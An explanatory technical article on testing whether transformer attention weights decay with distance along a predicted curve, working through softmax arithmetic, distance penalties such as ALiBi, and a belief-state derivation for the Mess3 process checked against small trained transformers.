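# Testing whether learned attention follows a predicted curve, such as exponential decay with distance

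## Attention weights, distance and the curves they might follow

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or other symbols. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Its characteristic part is attention. At each position, the network takes a weighted average of information from positions in the sequence, using weights it computes anew for each input. In a language model, the average covers only the current token and those before it.

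Attention weights often fall as distance, the number of tokens back to the other position, increases. An exponential curve, which drops by the same factor with each additional token, is a natural first guess. Testing whether a trained model's weights follow that curve is easier than testing whether anyone could have predicted it before looking at the model, and the two tests need different evidence.

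### From scores to weights

A model processing the four tokens *the cat sat down* holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. An attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first token receives from the second, and the second token's value is that information.

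Suppose *down*, at position 4, has the query (2, 1, 0, 1), and the keys at positions 1 to 4 are (0, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 1). Multiplying the query by each key, component by component, and adding the results gives 0, 2, 2 and 4. Vaswani and colleagues divide these sums by the square root of the number of components, here 2, because training would barely progress if the next step received large values. The raw scores are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 2.

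The next step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The powers are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 13.83, so the attention weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.53. They add up to 1. In symbols, for a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, with *m* components per vector:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{i,j'}}}, \qquad s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

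The sum stops at *i* because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and *e* to that power is 0. So *cat*, at position 2, can attend only to *the* and itself. If those two scores are 0 and 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. For *down*, which can attend to four positions, a score of 1 gave a weight of only 0.20.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head's choice of which tokens to read from is separable from what it moves. An output matrix turns each value into a value output vector $v_j$ (papers call it the OV vector), and the head adds $\sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$ to the vector at the query position. Suppose these value output vectors have two components and are (10, 0), (0, 2), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The head then adds (1.26, 0.20). In the first component, *the* supplies 0.72 and *down* supplies 0.53,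 although *the* has about a seventh of *down*'s weight.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the same mismatch in a real model, OpenAI's language model GPT-2, where tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors. To account for such mismatches, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. A token's influence doesn't necessarily decline with its attention weight. The outputs of all heads in a layer are also added together, so one head may carry information from distant tokens that another ignores.

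### The attention profile and four candidate curves

Write *d* = *i* − *j* for the distance. The attention profile of a head is its average weight at each distance:

$$P(d) = \operatorname{mean}_i \, A_{i,\,i-d}$$

where the mean runs over query positions and usually over many texts. Some researchers also average over heads, and that choice matters a good deal. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) computes profiles head by head, in models trained on artificial grammars, and finds that different heads and layers depend on distance in different ways. Now average two heads that are both perfectly exponential, one keeping half its weight with each further token and the other keeping nine tenths. Starting from equal weights at distance 0, the average keeps 70% on the first step and 76% on the second, and the figure creeps up towards 90%. The average of the two exponentials is not an exponential.

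Four curves come up repeatedly:

- The exponential, $P(d) = A_0 e^{-d/L}$. The decay factor, the ratio of the weights at two successive distances, is constant at $e^{-1/L}$. The decay length *L* is the distance over which the weight falls to about 37%.
- The power law, $P(d) = A_0 d^{-a}$. It falls by the same factor each time the distance doubles, so each further token costs less than the one before.
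- The stretched exponential, $P(d) = A_0 e^{-(d/L)^b}$ with *b* between 0 and 1. It drops fast at first and then more slowly than an exponential. At *b* = 1 it is an exponential.
- The exponential with a plateau, $P(d) = c + A_0 e^{-d/L}$, which levels off at a floor *c*.

Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, fitted the exponential, the power law and the stretched exponential to each head of a GPT-2 model. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, describe the average over all layers and heads in several language models as "exponential-then-plateau".

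The table gives one example of each curve, with parameters chosen so that all four equal 1 at distance 1 and 0.5 at distance 2.

| Curve | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 | d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (L = 1.44) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |
| Power law (a = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Stretched exponential (b = 0.5, L = 0.36) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
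| Exponential with plateau (c = 0.1, L = 1.23) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

Measurements at only two distances cannot separate the curves. At distance 4, the stretched exponential and the plateau are still within about 5% of each other, a difference that modest noise would hide. By distance 16, these two differ by a factor of 15, and the power law is about 2,000 times the plain exponential. Most of the information about shape is in the tail, where the weights are small and hard to measure well.

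### What the softmax does to a penalty on the score

Some transformers contain an explicit penalty for distance. Before the softmax they add to each score a term *f*(*d*), zero or negative, that depends only on how far back the key stands. Because $e^{s + f(d)} = e^{s} \cdot e^{f(d)}$, adding to the score multiplies the weight. Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson (2025), in *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting*, write the result as a weight proportional to $e^{f(d)}$, which holds exactly when the scores are otherwise equal. Two cases follow at once:

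$$f(d) = -\alpha d \;\Rightarrow\; e^{-\alpha d}, \qquad f(d) = -\alpha \log d \;\Rightarrow\; d^{-\alpha}$$

A score penalty that grows linearly with distance becomes an exponential decay factor in the attention weight, as in ALiBi, a common position encoding. A logarithmic penalty becomes a power-law factor.

With equal scores and a penalty of 0.693 per token, the weights of the same four tokens are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07 from nearest to farthest, each half the one before. With a penalty of log(1 + *d*), they are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The 1 is added to avoid the logarithm of 0, since every token is at distance 0 from itself. In *KERPLE*, Chi, Ramadge and colleagues (2022) built a logarithmic penalty of this kind into a language model, with learnable parameters. They also tried a penalty proportional to a power of the distance, which makes the weight a stretched exponential when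 the power is below 1. For the weight to level off, the penalty would have to stop growing with distance.

Softmax exponentiates attention scores, so a score that decays exponentially with distance does not give a weight that does the same. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, discuss an earlier method that adds an exponentially decaying bonus, $e^{-\lambda d}$, to the raw score. Setting aside a mixing factor, the weight is then proportional to $e^{e^{-\lambda d}}$, which falls from 2.72 at distance 0 towards 1 at long distances, not towards 0.

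Chi and colleagues also use the fact that adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. For one query, the ratio of two weights is $e$ raised to the difference of their scores. So a head with no built-in penalty can still produce exponential decay if its learned scores fall linearly with distance.

Lengthening the context changes attention weights but not the ratios between them. If *down* had four more earlier tokens, each with a score of 0, its weight on itself would drop from 0.53 to 0.41, even though its own score stayed the same. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) tracks raw scores for this reason. Its experiment inserts neutral filler between an important intermediate conclusion and the model's answer, and the longer context would shrink the weights even if distance had no effect.

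The discussion so far concerns a single layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that a decay mask, which penalizes distance, produces exponential decay within each attention map. But the combined effect of many layers need not fall steadily with distance, because early tokens gain importance as layers accumulate.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that attention falls with distance. Supporting it requires a measured profile of attention by distance and some evidence that the fall is not a by-product of the averaging method. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) computed the mean distance spanned by each attention head in GPT-2 small and found that it was greatest in the deepest layers. They first had to exclude attention to the first token of each sentence, which averaged 57%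 of the total. A position that attracts attention largely regardless of its content is called an attention sink. The mean distance also doesn't determine the shape of the curve, because many different curves share the same mean.

A researcher should test a named curve against rivals over a wide range of distances before claiming that it describes how attention falls. The averages that Dangal and Shakya publish for GPT-2 show why. Attention at 10, 20, 35 and 50 tokens is 48%, 24%, 14% and 10% of its value at 5 tokens. A power law with exponent 1 gives almost the same figures, at 50%, 25%, 14% and 10%. The match weakens only at longer distances. At 80 tokens, 8% remains, while the power law gives 6%. An exponential with a floor of 8% that passes through the measured values at 5 and 10 tokens gives 16% at 20 tokens, well below the measured 24%. The levelling-off may therefore be real, but an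 exponential looks doubtful for this profile. The profile also pools every head in the model, so it reveals little about any single head.

A good fit also doesn't establish what produces the curve. Lu notes that a head best fit by a stretched exponential might be mixing two ordinary exponentials with different decay lengths.

It is a stronger claim that a theory fixed the curve and its rate in advance. Here the evidence has to include a derivation, or at least a prediction on record before the measurement, and then a comparison in which nobody adjusts the rate to fit. Predictions differ in how much they commit to. Lu reasoned by analogy with electrons in insulators and registered an exponential beforehand, but with a decay length anywhere from 24 to 96 tokens in the middle layer. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer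 Representations*, left no such room: for Mess3, an artificial source of three-symbol sequences, their decay factor is 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is a known setting of the source. (They had noticed the pattern before they derived it, so "in advance" applies more comfortably to the further predictions they drew from the same equations.)

The remaining claim is that the model's output depends on the curve. Measuring the weights can't establish this because, as the four-token example showed, a token's contribution also depends on the size of the vector its weight multiplies. Testing the claim requires replacing the learned weights. If it is true, substituting the predicted curve should barely change the output, while a flat or differently shaped curve should make predictions worse.

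Results so far are mixed on how much such changes matter. Dangal and Shakya added a bias that raised the attention scores of function words and punctuation, and attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%. Behaviour did not change in GPT-2 or in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. They conclude that the average decline in attention is largely descriptive. But the bias targeted types of token rather than the shape of the decline, and they verified the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens.

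Hegazy and colleagues varied the shape of the distance penalty in a task that requires recalling the last stored digit after a long run of distractions. Their two-layer transformers scored around 100% with a power-law penalty, 85% with no penalty and 75% with a linear one. However, these curves were built into the models, and a model might depend less on a curve it happened to learn.

Saying that a transformer *implements* exponential decay means that a theory predicted the curve and its rate in advance, and that the model's output depends on that curve. Papers sometimes use the word when their only evidence is a good fit.

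A fitted curve summarises one dataset. Someone who fits an exponential to a model trained on Mess3 with *x* = 0.15 will find a decay factor near 0.55, but cannot use that number to predict the factor for a model trained with *x* = 0.25. The derivation gives 0.25 for that second model before anyone trains it. It also predicts that a single head must fail above *x* = 1/3, where the factor turns negative. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the model needs a second head to supply the alternating sign. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head models did worse in that range and that adding a second head restored the predicted pattern.

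## Deriving an exponential curve from the training data

The decay factor 1 − 3*x* follows from what an ideal predictor of Mess3 would have to know and how much of that one layer of attention could compute. Piotrowski and colleagues could calculate the first because they chose the source of the data, but working out the second requires some assumptions.

### Belief states

A hidden Markov model moves between states that an observer cannot see and emits a token at each step. Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and otherwise stays in the same state. It then emits the token with the same number as its current state with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. When *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70%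 of the time, and 60% of its tokens match its state.

An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can do no better than hold a probability for each state. That list of probabilities is a belief state. Before any token arrives it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a token 0 changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For the next token the observer first allows for a possible move, which gives (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), then multiplies each entry by the chance that the state would emit the token that actually came, and rescales. A second 0 gives (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). A 1 instead gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). In symbols, with the current belief η as a row of numbers:

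$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(z)}$ in row *k* and column *l* is the probability of moving from state *k* to state *l* and emitting token *z*. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new beliefs sum to 1. The update is recursive because each new belief is computed from the previous one.

A belief state contains more information about the future than a prediction of the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who has seen no tokens and one who has just seen 0, 1 both give even odds on the next token, but the second observer also knows that the token after that will be 0.

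Shai and colleagues then looked for belief states inside a transformer they had trained on Mess3. Each belief state is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all Mess3 sequences form a fractal. The researchers recorded the transformer's residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer adds to. An ordinary linear regression recovered the fractal from the 64 numbers in the final vector, even on the 80% of inputs held out of the fit. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so it would not have found the fractal in just any data.

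A second process emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For this process, the regression failed on the final layer but succeeded on all the layers joined together. Many of the process's 36 belief states share the same next-token forecast. Distances between the recovered points correlated much more strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) than with distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31).

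A regression of this kind finds information but doesn't show how the network computed it. And a layer of attention seems unable to perform the recursive update.

### A sum that attention can compute

A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it can't use its result at position 3 as an input to position 4. A head can only add up weighted value output vectors, and in the first layer each vector depends only on its own token and that token's position. Simplex (2025), a research group that includes several of these researchers, describes the resulting problem as finding one's belief about the hidden state by only adding contributions from single positions, without looking at the sequence as a whole.

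The answer that Piotrowski and colleagues propose is to start from the belief before any token and add a separate correction for each token seen:

$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left( b_{z_j} T^{\,i-j} - \pi \right)$$

π is the starting belief, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and $b_z$ is the belief of someone who has seen only the token *z*. The matrix *T* gives the probabilities of moving between states regardless of token, with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.15 elsewhere. Multiplying by *T* once for each step since position *j* carries the belief from that position forward to the present. Each bracket is therefore how much one token alone would shift the belief about the current state. They call the result constrained belief updating.

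The February 2025 text of the paper has two formulas for $b_z$, and they disagree. The first applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_z = \frac{\pi\, T^{(z)}}{\pi\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

For token 0 this gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), as above. The second formula, presented as a simpler equivalent, rescales each row of $T^{(z)}$ to sum to 1 and then averages the rows, which gives (0.522, 0.239, 0.239). Averaging assumes that all three previous states are still equally likely after the token is observed. But a process in state 0 emits a 0 next with probability 0.48, against 0.26 from either other state, so the token is also evidence about the previous state. Only the Bayes formula gives the conditional probability that the sum requires. The choice of formula doesn't affect the decay, because the two correction vectors point the same way and shrink at the same rate. They differ only in size, with corrections for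 state 0 of 0.267 and 0.189.

How close does the sum come to the recursive update? For the probability of state 0:

| Tokens seen | Recursive update | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| a long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum overshoots on runs because it treats each token independently, while two 0s in a row carry partly the same information. The overshoot is worse when tokens are more informative. At α = 0.8 and the same *x*, two 0s bring the "probability" of state 0 to 1.06. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the sum as a distribution over hidden states, but it can't be one when a value exceeds 1. It is better described as a point in the plane of the triangle, sometimes outside the triangle. In their account, the MLP, a small network that comes next in the layer and works on each position separately, moves these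 points towards the true belief states.

### How an eigenvalue sets the rate

The correction from a fresh token 0 is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). Its entries sum to zero, as they must, since raising one probability lowers the others. One step later, the first entry is

$$0.7 \times 0.267 + 0.15 \times (-0.133) + 0.15 \times (-0.133) = 0.147$$

which is 0.55 times what it was. The other two entries shrink by the same factor. This works for any correction, because if one entry is *c*, the other two sum to −*c*, and the new entry is (1 − 2*x*)*c* − *xc* = (1 − 3*x*)*c*. A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Mess3's matrix has just two distinct eigenvalues: 1, which belongs to the unchanging belief π, and 1 − 3*x*, which belongs to every possible correction.

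There is a more physical way to see it. As long as *x* is at most 1/3, a Mess3 process behaves exactly as if, at every step, it drew a completely new state at random with probability 3*x* and otherwise kept the old one. Information about an old state survives only if no redraw has happened since. At *x* = 0.15 the chance of escaping a redraw is 0.55 per step, so what a 0 adds to the probability of state 0 is:

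| Distance from the token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.267 | 0.147 | 0.081 | 0.044 |

For other hidden Markov models the same move takes more algebra. If *T* is diagonalizable, meaning roughly that it splits into independent directions that it only rescales, the sum becomes

$$r_i = \pi + \sum_{j=1}^{i} \; \sum_{\lambda \neq 1} \lambda^{\,i-j} \, b_{z_j} T_\lambda$$

where λ runs over the eigenvalues of *T* other than 1, and $T_\lambda$ picks out the part of the belief that belongs to λ. The part belonging to eigenvalue 1 has cancelled against the −π in each bracket. Distance now appears in one place only, as the power of λ.

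Under the Bayes formula, the whole Mess3 correction at distance *n* is (α − 1/3)(1 − 3*x*)ⁿ. Here α sets the size of the correction and *x* sets its decay rate, so models trained with different α but the same *x* should have the same decay factor.

That consequence is informative because an equally reasonable starting point violates it. If the head instead had to produce the weighted sum with the smallest squared error in the state probabilities, it would give older tokens less weight to allow for the overlap between tokens. With only two tokens, the best corrections at *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6 are 0.256 for the current token and 0.124 for the one before, a ratio of 0.49. With a long context, the ratio settles at about 0.47. This curve is also exponential, but its rate depends on α as well as *x*. A transformer isn't trained to minimise that error at that point in the network, so there's no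 particular reason to prefer this alternative. But it shows that the figure of 0.55 comes from the choice to use unadjusted corrections, not just from assuming that attention is optimal.

### From the sum to the attention weights

Nothing so far has involved attention weights. They enter through what Piotrowski and colleagues call an ansatz, an assumed form whose consequences one then checks: after the attention layer, the residual stream holds the constrained belief, and some linear map *f* reads it out. Write $u_i$ for the embedding, the vector at position *i* before attention, and ζ for 1 − 3*x*. For Mess3 the assumption is

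$$f(u_i) + \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, f(v_j) = \sum_{j \le i} \zeta^{\,i-j} \left( b_{z_j} - \pi \right)$$

The left side is what a one-head layer produces, and the right side is the sum of corrections. They then match the two sides source by source. For every earlier position *j*,

$$A_{i,j}\, f(v_j) = \zeta^{\,i-j} \left( b_{z_j} - \pi \right)$$

The value output vector $v_j$ is the same whichever later position reads it. It has no access to *i*, so it cannot shrink as the query moves away. The right side does shrink, and the attention weight is the only thing left that can account for it. Hence

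$$A_{i+m,\,j} = (1-3x)^m A_{i,j} \qquad \text{for } i > j$$

The condition *i* > *j* excludes the weight that a position gives to itself. When *i* = *j*, the embedding already supplies part of the correction, and the equation determines only the total correction.

### Down the columns, not along the rows

Laid out as a table with one row per query and one column per source, the relation runs down the columns. It fixes a source and follows the weight that this source receives as the query moves on. The profiles in most papers run the other way, from one query back over its sources. The two readings agree only under a further condition, which a small example makes visible. With ζ = 0.55:

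| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | | | |
| Query 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | |
| Query 3 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.53 | |
| Query 4 | 0.121 | 0.1375 | 0.25 | 0.4915 |

Every row sums to 1. Below the diagonal, the weights in each column are multiplied by exactly 0.55 at each step down. The first source's weights are 0.4, 0.22 and 0.121, and the second's are 0.25 and 0.1375. But in the last row, the weights from the nearest earlier source to the farthest are 0.25, 0.1375 and 0.121, so the ratio is 0.55 for the first step and 0.88 for the second.

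The reason is that source 1 started higher. A source's first-step weight, which is the weight it receives from the next position, is 0.4 for source 1 and 0.25 for the others. Along a row, the ratio between neighbouring sources' weights is 0.55 times the ratio of their first-step weights, so the row is exponential only where those first-step weights are equal. These numbers follow the pattern that Piotrowski and colleagues report in their trained model, where the first token's first-step weight was by far the largest and the rest were close together.

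The attention profile has the same problem. For this matrix it is 0.3, 0.179 and 0.121 at distances 1 to 3, so the successive ratios are 0.60 and 0.68. A researcher who fitted that profile might reject an exponential with factor 0.55, even though the head follows the derived relation exactly.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose a head has equal scores and a fixed penalty per token, as in ALiBi, so that the weights in each row fall by a factor of exactly 0.55 per token of distance. The weights for query 2 are then 0.355 and 0.645, and those for query 3 are 0.163, 0.297 and 0.540. The weight on the first source drops from 0.355 to 0.163, a factor of 0.46 rather than 0.55, because query 3's attention is spread over one more position. This discrepancy fades within a few positions, but in a ten-token context those positions make up a good part of the data.

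In the derived pattern the diagonal absorbs whatever the earlier sources leave over. That puts a ceiling on the first-step weights. If they are all equal, in a long sequence they can be at most 1 − ζ, here 0.45, or the weights on earlier tokens would sum to more than 1. Below the ceiling the theory doesn't say what they should be. It predicts how each column falls, and takes the height from which it falls as given. (A caption in the paper writes the decay as ζ to the power *n* − 1 and the main text as ζ to the power *n*, which amounts to a different choice of starting height.)

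### The predictions that come with it

The free heights would be a weakness if attention weights were all that the theory described. But the same equations tie them to the vectors. Setting *i* = *j* + 1 in the matched equation gives

$$f(v_j) = \frac{\zeta}{A_{j+1,\,j}} \left( b_{z_j} - \pi \right)$$

Two occurrences of the same token, at any positions, must have parallel value output vectors because the bracket depends only on the token. For Mess3, the three brackets point to the three corners of a triangle. The length of each vector must vary inversely with the first-step weight of its position, or an old token at a position with more attention would count for too much. In the example, source 1 has a weight of 0.4 and needs a vector 1.375 times the basic correction, while source 2 has a weight of 0.25 and needs a vector 2.2 times the basic correction, so the weight times the multiple is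 0.55 for both.

The weight on a position itself then determines the embedding:

$$f(u_j) = \left( 1 - \frac{\zeta A_{j,j}}{A_{j+1,\,j}} \right) \left( b_{z_j} - \pi \right)$$

So the embedding must lie along the same line as the value output vector. Its length, and whether it points the same or the opposite way, depend on how well the diagonal fits the exponential. When a position's first-step weight is exactly 0.55 times its weight on itself, the bracketed number is zero and the embedding contributes nothing. In the example, the bracketed number is −0.375, −0.32 and −0.166 for positions 1 to 3. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1, and its embedding must point opposite to the value output vector unless position 2 gives the first token a weight of at least 0.55.

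These linked predictions are harder tests than the decay alone, because many mechanisms could make attention fall off with distance, some of them exponentially. Few would also require vector lengths to rise in a stated proportion as first-step weights fall. The trained models mostly matched the predictions, except that the embeddings at the first two positions lay on the predicted line but had the wrong sign.

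### Which steps are assumptions

The arithmetic from the matched equation onwards is exact. What it rests on is of varying solidity.

*T* has a single eigenvalue besides 1 because of how Mess3 is defined. Mess3 also determines the starting belief, provided that the training sequences begin with the process in its stationary distribution, as Piotrowski and colleagues assume.

Using the sum of separate corrections is a choice, because other sums, including the least-squares one above, would also fit the form of attention. The derivation does not show that training would lead to this sum rather than another.

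The linear map *f* is an assumption with some support. Shai and colleagues showed that beliefs are linearly readable at the end of a network trained on Mess3, but the derivation requires the beliefs to be linearly readable earlier, between attention and the MLP, and to be the constrained beliefs at that point.

The equation alone also doesn't justify matching the two sides source by source. Attention weights normally depend on the tokens, since queries and keys do. If the weight on position 2 changed with the token at position 5, the contribution from position 2 would depend on both tokens, and no term on the right side does. The argument therefore requires attention weights that depend on position and very little on content. Even then, the two sums can be equal for every sequence without their terms matching, because adding a constant vector to one source's term and subtracting it from another's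 leaves the sum unchanged. Setting these constants to zero is natural because Mess3 treats its three tokens alike, but it is still a choice.

Finally, the derivation covers one head in the first layer. Piotrowski and colleagues warn in a footnote that the correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads. The abstract of their ICML 2025 version also reports experiments with deeper models, in which later layers refine the constrained beliefs. They leave open why gradient descent should arrive at this arrangement, so the theory describes a solution that a transformer could adopt but does not by itself guarantee that one will.

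### Several eigenvalues

Mess3 is unusually convenient in having one decay rate for everything. A small change to it shows what happens otherwise. Keep the tokens as they are, but let states 0 and 1 swap easily, with probability 0.3 in each direction, and let either of them exchange with state 2 only with probability 0.05. The matrix *T* now has eigenvalues 0.85 and 0.35 besides 1. The larger one governs how slowly the process forgets whether it was in state 2, and the smaller one how quickly it forgets which of the other two it was in. After a token 0, the corrections are:

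| Distance | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| 1 | 0.127 | −0.013 | −0.113 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.024 | −0.096 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.032 | −0.082 |

The entry for state 0 is a sum of two exponentials, so it has no constant decay factor. It keeps 48% of its size on the first step, 57% on the second and 68% on the third, and this percentage continues to rise towards 85%.

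The correction for state 1 is harder to reproduce because it changes direction as well as size. A new 0 makes state 1 less likely, but two steps later the same 0 makes it more likely, since the process may well have swapped by then. One attention head cannot do this because it can only multiply the vector from a given source by a number between 0 and 1. The exact solution needs a head for each eigenvalue, one with weights that fall by a factor of 0.85 per token and one by a factor of 0.35, each carrying its own part of the correction. A single head can only approximate this solution, and the equations no longer determine the curve.

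If an eigenvalue is negative, as in Mess3 above *x* = 1/3, or complex, the correction oscillates as it fades. When *T* is not diagonalizable, powers of the distance can multiply the exponentials. But if a hidden Markov model has finitely many states and its beliefs settle to π, the corrections eventually shrink at least as fast as some exponential. Under this theory, a true power law over unlimited distances would need a source with infinitely many states.

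## Checking the prediction in small trained transformers

Piotrowski and colleagues checked the derivation on single-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional vector at each position, an MLP of 256 units and one or two attention heads. They varied the two Mess3 settings, *x* and α, and trained a separate model on about 15 million tokens for each pair of values. The models learned only to predict the next token.

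The models learned a position vector of 64 numbers for each position in the context and added it to the vector of the token there. Unlike ALiBi's penalty, this encoding has no built-in bias toward nearby tokens, so a decay rate that changes with *x* would have to come from the training data. The sequences had no start token, so position 1 always held an ordinary symbol.

With three symbols, there are only 59,049 different sequences of ten tokens. The researchers ran the trained models on all of them and on every shorter sequence, so averages over these inputs have no sampling error. The results can still depend on chance in training, since a model that starts from different random weights may end up with different trained weights.

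### What matched

The most detailed results come from a one-head model with *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Its attention weights depended on distance and barely on which tokens appeared where. The weight *n* tokens back was close to 0.55ⁿ, apart from the starting heights, which the theory does not determine.

For ten positions, the table of attention weights has 45 entries below the diagonal. Given the nine first-step weights, the theory predicts the other 36 using one number, 0.55, which comes from the data source. These weights also determine the diagonal, because each row must sum to 1. The predicted and actual weights agree closely in the paper's plot.

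The value output vectors formed three clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle. Their lengths were also as predicted. Position 1, which had a much larger first-step weight, had the shortest vectors, and the vectors at the other positions were similar in length. Nearly all the variation in length is between position 1 and the rest, so the result confirms the direction of the inverse relation between weight and length better than its exact form.

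The sum of corrections also predicts where the residual stream should be after attention and before the MLP. The researchers examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Unlike a regression onto the belief states, this method doesn't use them, so it can't fit the data to them. The researchers found a fractal resembling the constrained beliefs after attention, and a different one resembling the true belief states after the MLP.

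The two targets are too close to distinguish on sequences like 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, which the paper uses to illustrate the mechanism. For that sequence, the sum of corrections puts the probability of state 0 at 0.489, and the recursive update puts it at 0.491. The targets differ noticeably on long runs of one token, where the sum overshoots the true belief, so the visible difference between the fractals must come largely from repetitive sequences.

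Another reason the geometric comparison is looser than the comparison of attention weights is that the researchers sometimes rotated the axes slightly to line them up with the theory. The theory also places the beliefs in a plane, but in this model the two leading directions hold only 89% of the variation after attention, and a third brings the total to 98.6%. The paper doesn't identify what the third direction represents. It could be position, since the position vectors are in the same stream.

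The theory also doesn't cover how the MLP turns one fractal into the other. Piotrowski and colleagues describe a smooth warping that stretches some regions and compresses others, but leave its mathematics for later work.

### Where the models departed from the theory

The researchers say that they don't know why the embeddings at the first two positions had the wrong sign.

In the earlier example, the first token's value output vector was 1.375 times the basic correction, and its embedding had to be −0.375 times that correction so that the two added up to 1. If the embedding had the right length but the wrong sign, they would add up to 1.75. After a single token 0, the stream would then hold 0.80 for state 0 instead of 0.60, and the MLP would have to remove the excess.

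The wrong sign for the embedding is a failure of the theory, but it doesn't affect the decay with distance. A token's embedding enters the sum only at its own position, while later positions receive the value output vector. The relation between attention weights at different distances therefore doesn't involve the embedding.

The prediction fails more gradually when α changes. The geometry after attention matched the theory well for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the mismatch grew outside that range, although the overall structure stayed similar. In its July 2025 report, Simplex also describes the fit after attention as good but imperfect, and mentions a few leads on the deviations without saying what they are.

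The location of the range suggests an explanation. At α = 1/3, every state emits all three tokens equally often, so a token gives no evidence about the state. Near that value, each token is weak evidence, and adding a separate correction for each one approximates Bayes' rule well. At α = 0.6, a token is three times as likely to come from its own state as from either of the others. At 0.8, it is eight times as likely, and the sum starts to give "probabilities" above 1. Departing from the plain sum would therefore improve a network's predictions more at these values than near 1/3.

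The paper does not report whether the decay factor changed along with the geometry. This matters because α does not affect the rate in the derivation.

### A slope that nobody fits

Ordinary curve fitting would choose the decay factor that best matches the measured weights. Almost any falling curve looks respectable under that treatment over ten tokens. Here the source fixes the factor. Following one source as the query moves away, the logarithm of the weight should fall along a straight line with slope

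$$\ln(1 - 3x)$$

For *x* = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, the slopes are −0.163, −0.598 and −1.386. The next table compares them with slopes from two alternatives. The first is a simple guess that attention to a token follows the chance that the process has stayed in the same state since that token, which is 1 − 2*x* per step. The second is the least-squares weighting, which accounts for the overlap between tokens. Its values are for α = 0.6 and a long context.

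| *x* | Derived slope | Slope if the factor is 1 − 2*x* | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.163 | −0.105 | −0.297 |
| 0.15 | −0.598 | −0.357 | −0.762 |
| 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.693 | −1.559 |

A reader should ask for a plot with one point per trained model, with the predicted slope, ln(1 − 3*x*), on the horizontal axis and the measured slope on the vertical. To measure the slope, one would take the log weights in each source's column from the first step onwards, excluding the diagonal, and fit straight lines with a separate intercept for each source and one shared slope. If the theory is right, the points fall on the line where the measured and predicted slopes are equal.

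A high correlation would not be enough to confirm the prediction. Across the three values of *x* in the table, the slopes for 1 − 2*x* have a correlation of 0.997 with the derived slopes, but at *x* = 0.25 they are half as steep as the derived slope.

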